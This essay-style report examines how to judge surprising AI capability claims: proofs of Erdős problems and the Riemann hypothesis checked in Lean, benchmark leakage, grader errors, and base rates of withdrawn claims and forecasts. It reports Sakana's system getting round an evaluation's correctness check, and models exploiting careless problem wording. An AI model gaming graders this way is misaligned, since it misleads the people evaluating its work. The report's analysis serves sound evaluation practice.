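The same collection includes a smaller surprise that held up. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on gradient descent, a method that finds the minimum of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. The paper is about how large the steps can be for the curve of successive values to be convex, meaning that each improvement is no bigger than the one before. The first version contained a proof for steps up to 1/L, where L measures how sharply the function's slope can change. A second version, which the model did not receive, raised the limit to 1.75/L, the best possible. GPT-5 Pro produced a proof for steps up to 1.5/L in about 17 minutes.

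Here a published answer existed and the model could have found it. Bubeck checked the proof, looked through the reasoning trace for web searches and found none, and judged the paper too recent to be in the training data. The proof also took a different route from the one in the second version. The weaker result is also evidence against copying, because a model that had copied the answer would have reached 1.75/L. He also says this was the first paper he tried, so the result wasn't the best of many attempts.

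That winter, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had studied some mathematics at college, were giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof of problem 333, which he believed was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved autonomously before any human had. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts that another user pointed out within hours that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and said it was the second time he had made it.

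By 4 January the pair had a solution to problem 728. This time nobody could find an earlier one, and Aristotle, an AI tool from the company Harmonic, certified the logic. Their previous result, less than two weeks earlier, came from a closely related model and the same list of problems, but an old paper already contained a solution. Problem 728 was still a modest success, since Liu describes it as minor and within reach of known methods.

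In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. Of the thirteen the team had resolved, it had solved four itself and found old, forgotten solutions to the other nine.

### Three older cases

In June 2023, *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* reported that GPT-4, with suitable prompting, had correctly answered every question in a test set from MIT courses. Three MIT students checked the released data and found that some questions were impossible to answer from the information given, which makes a perfect score suspicious for the same reason as the `edit_only` pass. They also found that some prompts contained worked examples almost identical to the question. GPT-4 graded its own answers against the official solutions, and the system tried further prompts when an answer was marked wrong. The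 authors later withdrew the paper.

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced in February 2025 that its AI system could write code for Nvidia chips that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard versions. Outside programmers reran the code and found that one program, advertised as about 150 times faster than the original, was about three times slower. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way round the correctness check in the evaluation code. The fault was in the grader, and nothing had leaked from the training data.

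OpenAI's o3 is harder to classify. In December 2024 the company announced a score of over 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored about 2%. Only later did it become public that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. But that version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may also have used more computing power, a stronger harness and a different selection of problems. The gap was too big to be chance, but nobody showed that o3 had trained on the questions. Even the lower score was about five times the previous best, so an evaluator who dismissed the whole result as a leak would have missed real progress.

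### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. Place n points on a plane and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and cleverer arrangements give more. Erdős conjectured that the count never exceeds

n^(1 + o(1)),

where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. The model found arrangements that beat this bound, so the exponent does not settle down to 1.

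Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. The method was also unexpected, because it used algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Older work therefore contained no disproof to copy.

Nine mathematicians, including Bloom, checked the argument and published a streamlined version alongside the announcement. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Bloom had publicly corrected OpenAI's claim seven months earlier, so his support carries some extra weight.

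The idea proved useful in later work. Within weeks, human mathematicians substantially improved the result. Four of them, again including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof, according to Liu.

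Some surprising results are much easier to check. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. Under the conjecture, a map built from polynomials is reversible if a certain determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is a nonzero constant. Alpöge's example has a nonzero constant determinant but sends different points to the same place. Anyone with algebra software can confirm both facts without knowing how he found the example, and other researchers verified it in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day. Liu notes that specialists care most about the two-dimensional version, which the example leaves open.

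### How to trust a proof that nobody has read

A general proof is harder to check than a counterexample, and the AI proofs of November 2026 were far too long or too new for referees to read first. They came with versions in Lean instead. On 12 November, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) set out four questions to ask about such a proof. The post is by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean:

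1. Does the formal statement say what the theorem says?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

His example for the first question is a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample to this correct-looking statement. A model told to prove or disprove it could disprove it in one line without refuting the actual theorem.

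The presence of Lean code can also mislead. Of the 290 OpenAI results from October 2026 that came with code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers proves a conjecture from 1960 in full generality, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about where a function that encodes the prime numbers equals zero. He released about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no conventional paper.

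There were good reasons for doubt. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. Claude had tried and failed only three months earlier, producing a result on a related question instead. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

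Leakage was never a serious explanation, because nobody had a proof. The main alternative was a grader error, and Buzzard's four questions cover the ways the grader could have been wrong. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day.

The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge had not written the statement that his code proved. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. The checkers worked on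 an inert copy, so malicious code in the original could not interfere with them.

Using several checkers matters because Lean's kernel has had the kind of bug Buzzard asks about in his fourth question. It matters even more when a claim is unlikely to be right to begin with. Suppose one in 10,000 claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis is right. If the checks accept one wrong proof in 1,000, a claim that passes has only a 9% chance of being right. If they accept one in a million, the chance is 99%. The actual error rate is unknown, but separately written checkers are unlikely to share a bug.

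Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes another full check, run on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel accepted the roughly 1.5 million declarations the theorems depend on. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It proves the same statements, and six kernels accepted it.

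These checks leave no reasonable doubt that the proof is correct, but people are still working out why the result is true. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and leaves thirteen of the necessary steps unproved. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's original remark that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages was a joke. The real figure was about 60,000.

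The proof also doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites an account of months of repeated work under Alpöge's expert guidance. An evaluator can be certain that the theorem is true and still be unsure how much credit to give the model.

Torres also reports that on the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a colleague's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a human. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

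### VP ≠ VNP and the polynomial Hirsch conjecture

Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. The determinant adds some products of entries and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant, but according to the conjecture, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n, the number of rows.

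Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two results. Anthropic's proof shows that the calculation needs at least

exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))

steps, for some positive constant c. The exponent on the right keeps growing with n, so it eventually passes any fixed power. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which gives a slightly weaker bound but is still enough to settle the conjecture.

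The result was surprising because complexity theorists had seen this as an easier problem to solve before tackling P ≠ NP, the most famous question in their field, yet had made little progress for decades. Neither proof uses the elaborate research programme that mathematicians had developed to solve the problem. Both came with Lean versions, which Aaronson considers a higher standard of certainty than journals normally require.

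The two proofs, produced in one day, are weaker evidence that models can find such ideas reliably than two unrelated discoveries would be. Aaronson's first impression was that their techniques are similar, and both companies' models have learned from much the same literature. The truth of the theorem doesn't depend on whether the discoveries were independent, since each proof has its own certificate.

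OpenAI followed on 24 November with a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that on a solid with n flat faces in d dimensions, you can walk along the edges from any corner to any other in at most n − d steps, each step being one edge. A cube has six faces in three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a solid that needs about 5% more steps than Hirsch allowed. That left open whether some polynomial in n and d always gives a high enough limit. OpenAI's model proved that none does, and the proof passed a check in Lean.

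The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was surprising in a different way, because the answer itself contradicted no consensus. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains that specialists had disagreed about whether the conjecture was true. By then even the arrival of an AI solution "felt inevitable" to her, though the same announcement a year earlier would have astonished almost everyone. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI did not disclose the computing time, the prompt or the amount of human steering. As with the Riemann hypothesis, the model's success rate is still unknown even though the theorem is settled.

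### Early signs that separated the cases

| Claim | Did a usable answer already exist? | What decided the case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's 31 tasks | Yes, in public code and release notes | Its written reasoning, then recall probes | Exposure |
| Ten Erdős problems | Yes, in published papers | The keeper of the list | Literature search, not proof |
| Erdős problem 333 | Yes, in a 1977 paper | A reader who knew the paper | Already solved |
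| MIT exams | Yes, in the prompts and answer key | Students who read the data | Withdrawn |
| Sakana's speed-ups | No | Programmers who reran the code | Grader error |
| o3 on FrontierMath | Yes, and OpenAI had access to most of it | A test of the public model | Lower score, no proven leak |
| Unit distances | No | Nine mathematicians | Stood |
| Jacobian conjecture | No | Direct calculation and Isabelle | Stood |
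| Riemann hypothesis | No | Several independent proof checkers | Stood |
| VP ≠ VNP | No | Lean | Stood |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | No | Lean | Stood |

Whether an earlier answer existed best separates the two groups, but Barreto didn't know about the 1977 paper when he posted his proof. An evaluator can find out on the first day whether specialists have searched for earlier solutions, as they usually have for a famous problem. Even an earlier answer doesn't prove leakage, as Bubeck's step-size experiment shows.

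A second early sign is a success that needed information the model shouldn't have had. GPT-5.2 supplied a name that the task didn't give, and GPT-4 got full marks on questions that nobody could have answered. In such cases, a higher score should make the evaluator more suspicious.

The amount of material released at the start affects how soon people find out whether a claim is true, but it is a poor guide to the answer. The MIT team and Sakana published enough for outsiders to find the faults quickly, and Alpöge published enough for them to confirm his proof in a day. On the same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster posted a heavily AI-assisted proof about the unforced Navier–Stokes equations, and Liu reported later in November that they had not released its numerical part. If outsiders can't check a claim, a lack of objections is much weaker evidence that it is true.

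The size of the surprise did not distinguish results traced to leakage from results that stood. The least expected success in the table, on the Riemann hypothesis, stood. The company behind a result did not distinguish them either, since OpenAI appears in both groups.

We can't estimate from these cases how often surprising results are genuine, because people remember them for being spectacular. Suppose 100 of 1,000 surprising results come from leaks and somebody discovers half of those leaks. If one exposed leak in ten becomes famous, but only one genuine result in a hundred, the famous cases will consist of five leaks and nine genuine results. Leaks would make up about 36% of the famous cases, although their true share is 10%. Nobody would list the 50 undiscovered leaks as leaks.

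Every major success here that stood is in mathematics, where a computer can check a complete proof, while most of the failures involve benchmarks or software, where graders are weaker. A surprising result in biology or computer security may have no equivalent of Lean, and could remain in doubt for months. To estimate how often such claims fail, evaluators need a set of cases chosen before the outcomes were known, like the 700 conjectures DeepMind's team used.

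## How often surprising claims are withdrawn or reduced

The best evidence would be a register that recorded every AI capability claim when it was announced and followed it for several years. A list of retractions isn't enough, because it shows how many claims failed but not how many were made.

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) used an AI model to go through all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the main preprint server between 1 March and 20 August 2026. In 1,712 of them, their authors disclosed that AI had made a substantive contribution. These papers dealt with named open problems 717 times, and in 510 of those cases the authors described the problem as fully resolved. Because the labels rest on the authors' own descriptions, these figures count claims and don't measure how many were right.

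Base rates therefore have to come from smaller sets where someone counted both the claims and the failures, and most of these are also in mathematics.

### From 700 problems to four new solutions

The most complete count comes from *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind-led study of 700 Erdős problems. In December 2025, the team ran the research agent Aletheia on every problem that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia's built-in AI checker let through 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians reviewed these answers and could not give a clear verdict on 12, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended.

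| Verdict on the other 200 answers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct as intended | 13 | 6.5% |

Most misreadings arose because Aletheia had not been given the website's definitions, so it interpreted a technical term in a different but valid sense. Other problem statements contained mistakes, some of them Erdős's own. For example, Aletheia solved a non-trivial version of problem 75 before specialists noticed that Erdős's wording was flawed.

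In five of the 13 answers that were correct as intended, Aletheia pointed to a published solution. In four more, it worked out a solution, and people later found an earlier one in print. The other four seemed new, though two of them solved only one part of a multi-part problem. The team's specialists thought none of the four would make a research paper by itself.

Even these verdicts involved some judgement. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer to problem 1051. Four accepted it. The fifth rejected it because a key step cited "standard" theorems without details, and the graders still disagreed after discussing it.

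### Why five of nine is the relevant figure

At one point the team believed nine of the solutions were new. That number fell to four as the team searched the literature, showed the solutions privately to outside experts and then published them. Every reduction came from working out what was already in the literature, not from a mathematical error.

Someone who hears that an AI system has solved an obscure open problem can learn more from this drop from nine to four than from the 137 flawed answers. The team's mathematicians rejected those 137 before anyone could announce them. The nine had already passed a check of the mathematics and looked new, which is roughly where a claim stands when a careful team announces it.

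Five failures in nine is a rate of 56%, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from 21% to 86% (95% confidence interval). The nine also came from one system and one list of problems, and nine was the highest the count reached. Feng and colleagues find it plausible that people discovered the remaining solutions years ago and never published them because they seemed unimportant. If one more turns out to be old, the rate will rise to 67%.

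The same four solutions give very different percentages depending on what one divides by.

| Four new solutions as a share of | Percentage | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 700 problems attempted | 0.6% | How often does the system solve a listed problem for the first time? |
| 200 graded answers | 2% | How much does approval by the AI checker mean? |
| 63 technically correct answers | 6% | How much does a valid proof mean? |
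| 13 answers correct as intended | 31% | How often is a real answer also new? |
| 9 answers once thought new | 44% | How often does an apparent first survive? |

Nine of the 13 successes were on problems that someone had already solved, although such problems are probably a small part of the list. If 5% of the 700 problems had a forgotten solution, Aletheia succeeded on 9 of those 35 (26%) and 4 of the other 665 (0.6%), so success was 43 times as likely on a problem with a forgotten solution. If the share was 15%, success was still about 13 times as likely.

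In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) collected 2,261 conjectures from recent papers, all of which one AI model had labelled as open. A second model classified 337 of them (15%) as not genuine open conjectures. A solved problem may be easier than an unsolved one, or the model attempting it may have absorbed the solution in training. Either way, already-solved problems will make up a far larger share of a model's successes than of the list it worked through.

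### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In a much bigger release, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised another 14 papers, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and fixing an outdated citation, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

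In those first days, OpenAI withdrew 0.4% of the manuscripts and revised 1.9%. One mistake caused all three withdrawals, so they amount to a single failure.

These figures look far better than five in nine, but they measure something else. A spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI withdraws a paper only when it can't repair it, so a paper with a serious gap counts as revised if somebody fills the gap. A proof that turns out to have been known already may lead to neither a withdrawal nor a revision. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examines 38 prominent families of results from the release and lists "rediscovery without citation" among the recurring patterns.

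Closer checking found many more mistakes. In November, Liu reported that OSVerify, an AI tool for refereeing proofs, had found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. One of these problems, about Kakeya sets in four dimensions, also appears in the October release. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The preprints' main conclusions still held after revision.

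A paper that needs a correction can still be right about its main claim, and human mathematicians publish such papers too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 papers from one of the field's leading journals. AI audits found that seven of them left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

### Did results with Lean proofs do better?

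A complete formal proof in Lean can't contain a sign error in any step it covers. OpenAI warned when it published the manuscripts that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website.

The early withdrawals add almost nothing to that argument. About 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof, so if the sign error had occurred in a random result, the chance of that result lacking such a proof would have been about 58%. The reason to place more trust in the Lean-checked results is how Lean works, not a difference in withdrawal rates.

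A Lean proof may also cover only part of a claim. In a first reading, Xie labelled 19 of the 38 families as having their main result in Lean. One partly covered claim concerns the Mahler conjectures, which are about how small the product of the volumes of a convex shape and its dual can be. The manuscript claims both the symmetric and the general case, but Xie lists a Lean proof only for the symmetric one. Buzzard also found that the main theorem was missing from the code for about 38 of 290 results.

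The formal statement can also be wrong. People wrote and reviewed the 50 formal statements in the *Annals* dataset by hand, yet the AI audits found mistakes in 11 of them (22%). The team fixed these mistakes before release. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had 511 accepted corrections by 2 October 2026. That is about one for every seven statements, though several corrections may concern the same statement.

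Lean greatly reduces the risk that a claim is false, but it doesn't check whether the result is new. In the 700-problem study, a perfect proof checker would have rejected Aletheia's 137 flawed answers. But if the formal statements had contained the same misreadings, it would have accepted all 63 technically correct answers, including the 50 that solved a misread version of the problem and the nine that repeated or located earlier solutions.

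### Smaller sets

In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten advances on problems that it said had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without proper credit. The proof about packing balls in high-dimensional space depended on an argument that Steven Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016. The other result was a group, an algebraic structure, that simpler groups cannot approximate in a certain way, and the key step in its proof combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

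OpenAI then changed its wording about earlier progress. Nobody in Howlett's account disputes that the theorems are true, so the two results count as reduced claims, not withdrawn ones. Andreas Thom, who co-authored the two earlier papers on groups, called that proof "creative and at the same time elementary".

According to PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*, an automated news summary, experts thought at least five of OpenAI's ten attempts at the first batch of First Proof were probably correct. Another attempt had seemed correct earlier but turned out to be mathematically wrong, so one of about six apparent successes failed.

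| Claims | Outcome counted | Count | 95% range for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia's apparently new solutions | Found in earlier literature | 5 of 9 | 21–86% |
| OpenAI's ten advances | Earlier progress understated | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| OpenAI's First Proof successes | Proof wrong | 1 of about 6 | 0.4–64% |
| OpenAI preprints checked with OSVerify | Main conclusion lost | 0 of 11 | 0–28% |
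| OpenAI's October manuscripts | Withdrawn in the first days | 3 of 722 | 0.1–1.2% |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | Revised in the first days | 14 of 722 | 1.1–3.2% |

The ranges allow only for chance and treat the claims in each row as independent, which makes the range for the October withdrawals too narrow. Averaging the rows would be a mistake because they cover different kinds of failure, found after different amounts of checking.

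### What distorts the counts

People rarely report failed attempts. When OpenAI announced its ten advances and the small cost of each, Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised statistics on attempted problems, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the total as about 4,000.

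The number of attempts matters because each failed attempt is another chance for the checks to accept a wrong proof. OpenAI described about 234 of its October results as full solutions. If its checks accepted one in every 1,000 wrong proofs, about four of those 234 would be wrong. If they accepted one in every 100, about 38 would be wrong, or 16%. The Lean proofs should keep the real number lower, but a reader cannot make this estimate without knowing the number of attempts.

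Selecting which results to publish can hide a model's failures, even when researchers are open about their methods. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) used AI models to prove five new results about Banach spaces, which are vector spaces, often infinite-dimensional, with a notion of length. They also built a system that searches papers for open questions and tries to answer them. They say many of the model's claimed solutions held up when checked. But they chose which outputs to develop and publish, so the five finished proofs don't show how often the model was wrong.

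Feng and colleagues reported their failure counts prominently on Terence Tao's advice. They argue that success stories also leave out the time people spend checking proofs, finding subtle errors and searching for sources the model did not credit. This work can take more expert time than the model saves, even when the claim holds up.

Recent claims have also had little time to fail. If q is the share of claims with a flaw and F(t) is the chance that somebody finds a given flaw by time t, then

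observed failure rate at time t = q × F(t).

An early count has to be divided by F(t), which nobody knows for the October release. The figures below show how much the result depends on its value.

| Share of flaws found in the first days | Implied share eventually withdrawn | Implied share withdrawn or revised |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 5% |
| 10% | 4% | 24% |
| 5% | 8% | 47% |

Some of these papers are 170 to 200 pages long, so it seems unlikely that readers found half the flaws within days. An overlooked earlier solution may take even longer to find. Aletheia's solution to problem 1089 followed from an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors apparently didn't realize they had answered one of Erdős's questions.

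Claims also vary widely in how much scrutiny they receive. Liu describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory question open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with leading AI models found no error in an early draft, but OSVerify then found one. Someone counting failures after the twelfth round would have recorded the draft as sound. Agreement among many similar checkers can be weak evidence, as can repeated votes by one AI judge.

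Jenne and colleagues removed one source of bias by drawing 200 conjectures at random from their collection. They gave each to up to three OpenAI models in turn. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84% of these passed a review by another copy of the model that had produced them. No expert checked the answers, so the 84% is not a success rate. Aletheia's checker approved 212 answers, most of which were wrong, although the newer models are probably more reliable.

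Some of the proposed counterexamples seem to exploit careless wording. One refuted a number theory conjecture using the trivial group, which has only one element and which the conjecture was probably meant to exclude. In the first two rounds, an AI reviewer judged that a specialist would routinely try about 60% of the accepted counterexamples. If experts graded all 125 answers, we would have a much better base rate than any collection of famous cases can provide.

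Each outcome also needs its own count. A paper can be withdrawn because its proof is wrong, reduced because its result was already known, or traced to leakage because the model had access to the answer. Aletheia's reasoning logs contained no sign that it took its four rediscovered solutions directly from the literature, though it might have absorbed them in training. The five failures in nine therefore don't mean that 56% of the answers leaked.

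Whether a result is new can be ambiguous. Feng and colleagues list problem 281 among those that AI systems have solved autonomously, because the AI's argument differs from the published one, but they also mention it among the results that turned out to be redundant. It would count as a success in a register of new proofs but as a failure in a register of first solutions.

### Choosing a reference class

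A reference class is the set of past cases from which an evaluator takes a base rate. The choice of class can matter more than any later calculation. Jin and colleagues found 510 problems described as fully resolved. About two of those claims would fail at the October release's early withdrawal rate of 0.4%, compared with about 280 at the rate for Aletheia's apparently new solutions.

Neither class fits the 510 claims well. The early withdrawals cover only a few days and don't account for novelty. Aletheia worked through a public list on which many problems were obscure, while the 510 claims appear in papers whose authors had reason to search the literature first. It would be better to have specialists check a random sample of 50 of the 510. If five failed, the 95% range for the failure rate across the whole set would be about 3% to 22%, which is narrower than the range from Aletheia's nine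 cases and is based on the 510 claims themselves.

When such a sample isn't available, the evaluator should decide which failure to predict, then look for cases that had passed the same checks. An Erdős problem that a model solved last week, with a correct proof but no thorough literature search, can be compared with Aletheia's nine. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't, because generations of specialists would have noticed an earlier one. For an unformalised proof of a famous conjecture, the eleven preprints are a better comparison, and they suggest that mistakes are very common but usually repairable.

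Cases remembered for being spectacular make a poor reference class, for the reasons given in the previous section. The survey *From Solvers to Research* similarly warns that its selected cases don't provide an estimate of success across the field.

### From a count to a prior

Once there is a count, a simple formula turns it into a probability. If an evaluator starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and k of n comparable claims have failed, then

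probability that the next one fails = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

For five failures in nine, this gives 6/11, or about 55%, with a 95% chance that the underlying rate is between 26% and 81%. The evaluator should keep the range and check whether it affects the decision. Suppose specialists then search the literature for a week and find nothing, and that such a search would find a solution 80% of the time if one existed.

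| Rate taken from the reference class | Chance of an earlier solution after the search |
|---|---|
| 26% | 7% |
| 55% | 20% |
| 81% | 46% |

After the search, the solution is more likely than not to be new across the whole range. An evaluator could report this with some confidence, but for now should include a caveat if calling it the first solution.

These rates describe claims made after a model had succeeded, so they already take the success into account. Using 55% as the prior probability of a leak or grader error, and then updating on the success, would count the success twice.

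Yu and colleagues' stricter tests rejected 20% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. In the original railway example, the evaluators put the chance of grader error at 1% before the test and 14% after the pass. The 20% is comparable to the 14%, since both apply to work that has already passed. To reach 20% in the railway example, the evaluators would only have to raise their initial estimate from 1% to about 1.5%. Even 1.5% is probably too low, since the railway task is much harder than an ordinary bug fix.

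## How often forecasters underrated real progress

A pass is surprising only relative to a forecast, so a long run of surprises may mean that forecasters expect too little. Suppose that events to which a group of experts gives a 2% chance actually happen 6% of the time. If the evaluators in the railway example took their 2% prior on ability from those experts, they should triple it to 6%, which would raise the probability of real ability after the pass from 22% to 47%.

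To measure such a bias, we need questions chosen and forecasts recorded before anyone knew the outcomes. Stories about experts who changed their minds are weaker evidence, because magazines rarely profile experts whose cautious bets are still going well. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, for example, describes how the mathematician Daniel Litt bet in 2025 that AI would not write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, and had conceded by August 2026.

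### Forecasts from 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes are now known. Four of those 38 were about AI benchmarks or contests.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
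|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All three benchmark scores were well above what the forecasters had anticipated, so the low probabilities they gave those scores weren't just a result of many scores being possible. They also got the Olympiad question wrong, which was a yes-or-no question. Anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four forecasts wrong, so the four misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

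The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So they were not cautious about all new technology, and their record on AI doesn't justify raising every low forecast.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. Combining their forecasts helped, but still showed no advantage over the program. This supports trend-based priors only modestly, because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

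### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A later group of forecasters did much better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the best benchmark scores AI would reach by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
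| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

These forecasters came mostly through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They also had some help because OpenAI's o3 raised the FrontierMath record to 24% and the SWE-bench Verified record to 71.7% while the survey was under way. Even so, their forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the explanations some of them gave and found that they had often ignored the existing trend and reasoned that the benchmark looked hard.

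The forecasters clearly overestimated only one benchmark score, on SWE-bench Verified, and that may be partly because faulty tasks held scores down. Epoch AI doubted this explanation, citing estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. But OpenAI's audit found serious faults in at least 16% of them, so a model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would have scored 83.6%.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts what length of software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. This is a stricter version of METR's time horizon, which uses a 50% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported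 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The panel's median forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies one doubling about every seven months. METR (2026) gives the same doubling time for 2019 to 2025. The forecast was therefore in line with the long-run trend, but it looked too low within three weeks because progress had sped up.

In January 2026, when the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, forecast where it would be by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 in case the trend had sped up, with an 80th percentile of about 40. By March a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. She may have judged it too soon.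 In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached up to 27 hours. They used a new and harder set of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but her January median has held up rather well.

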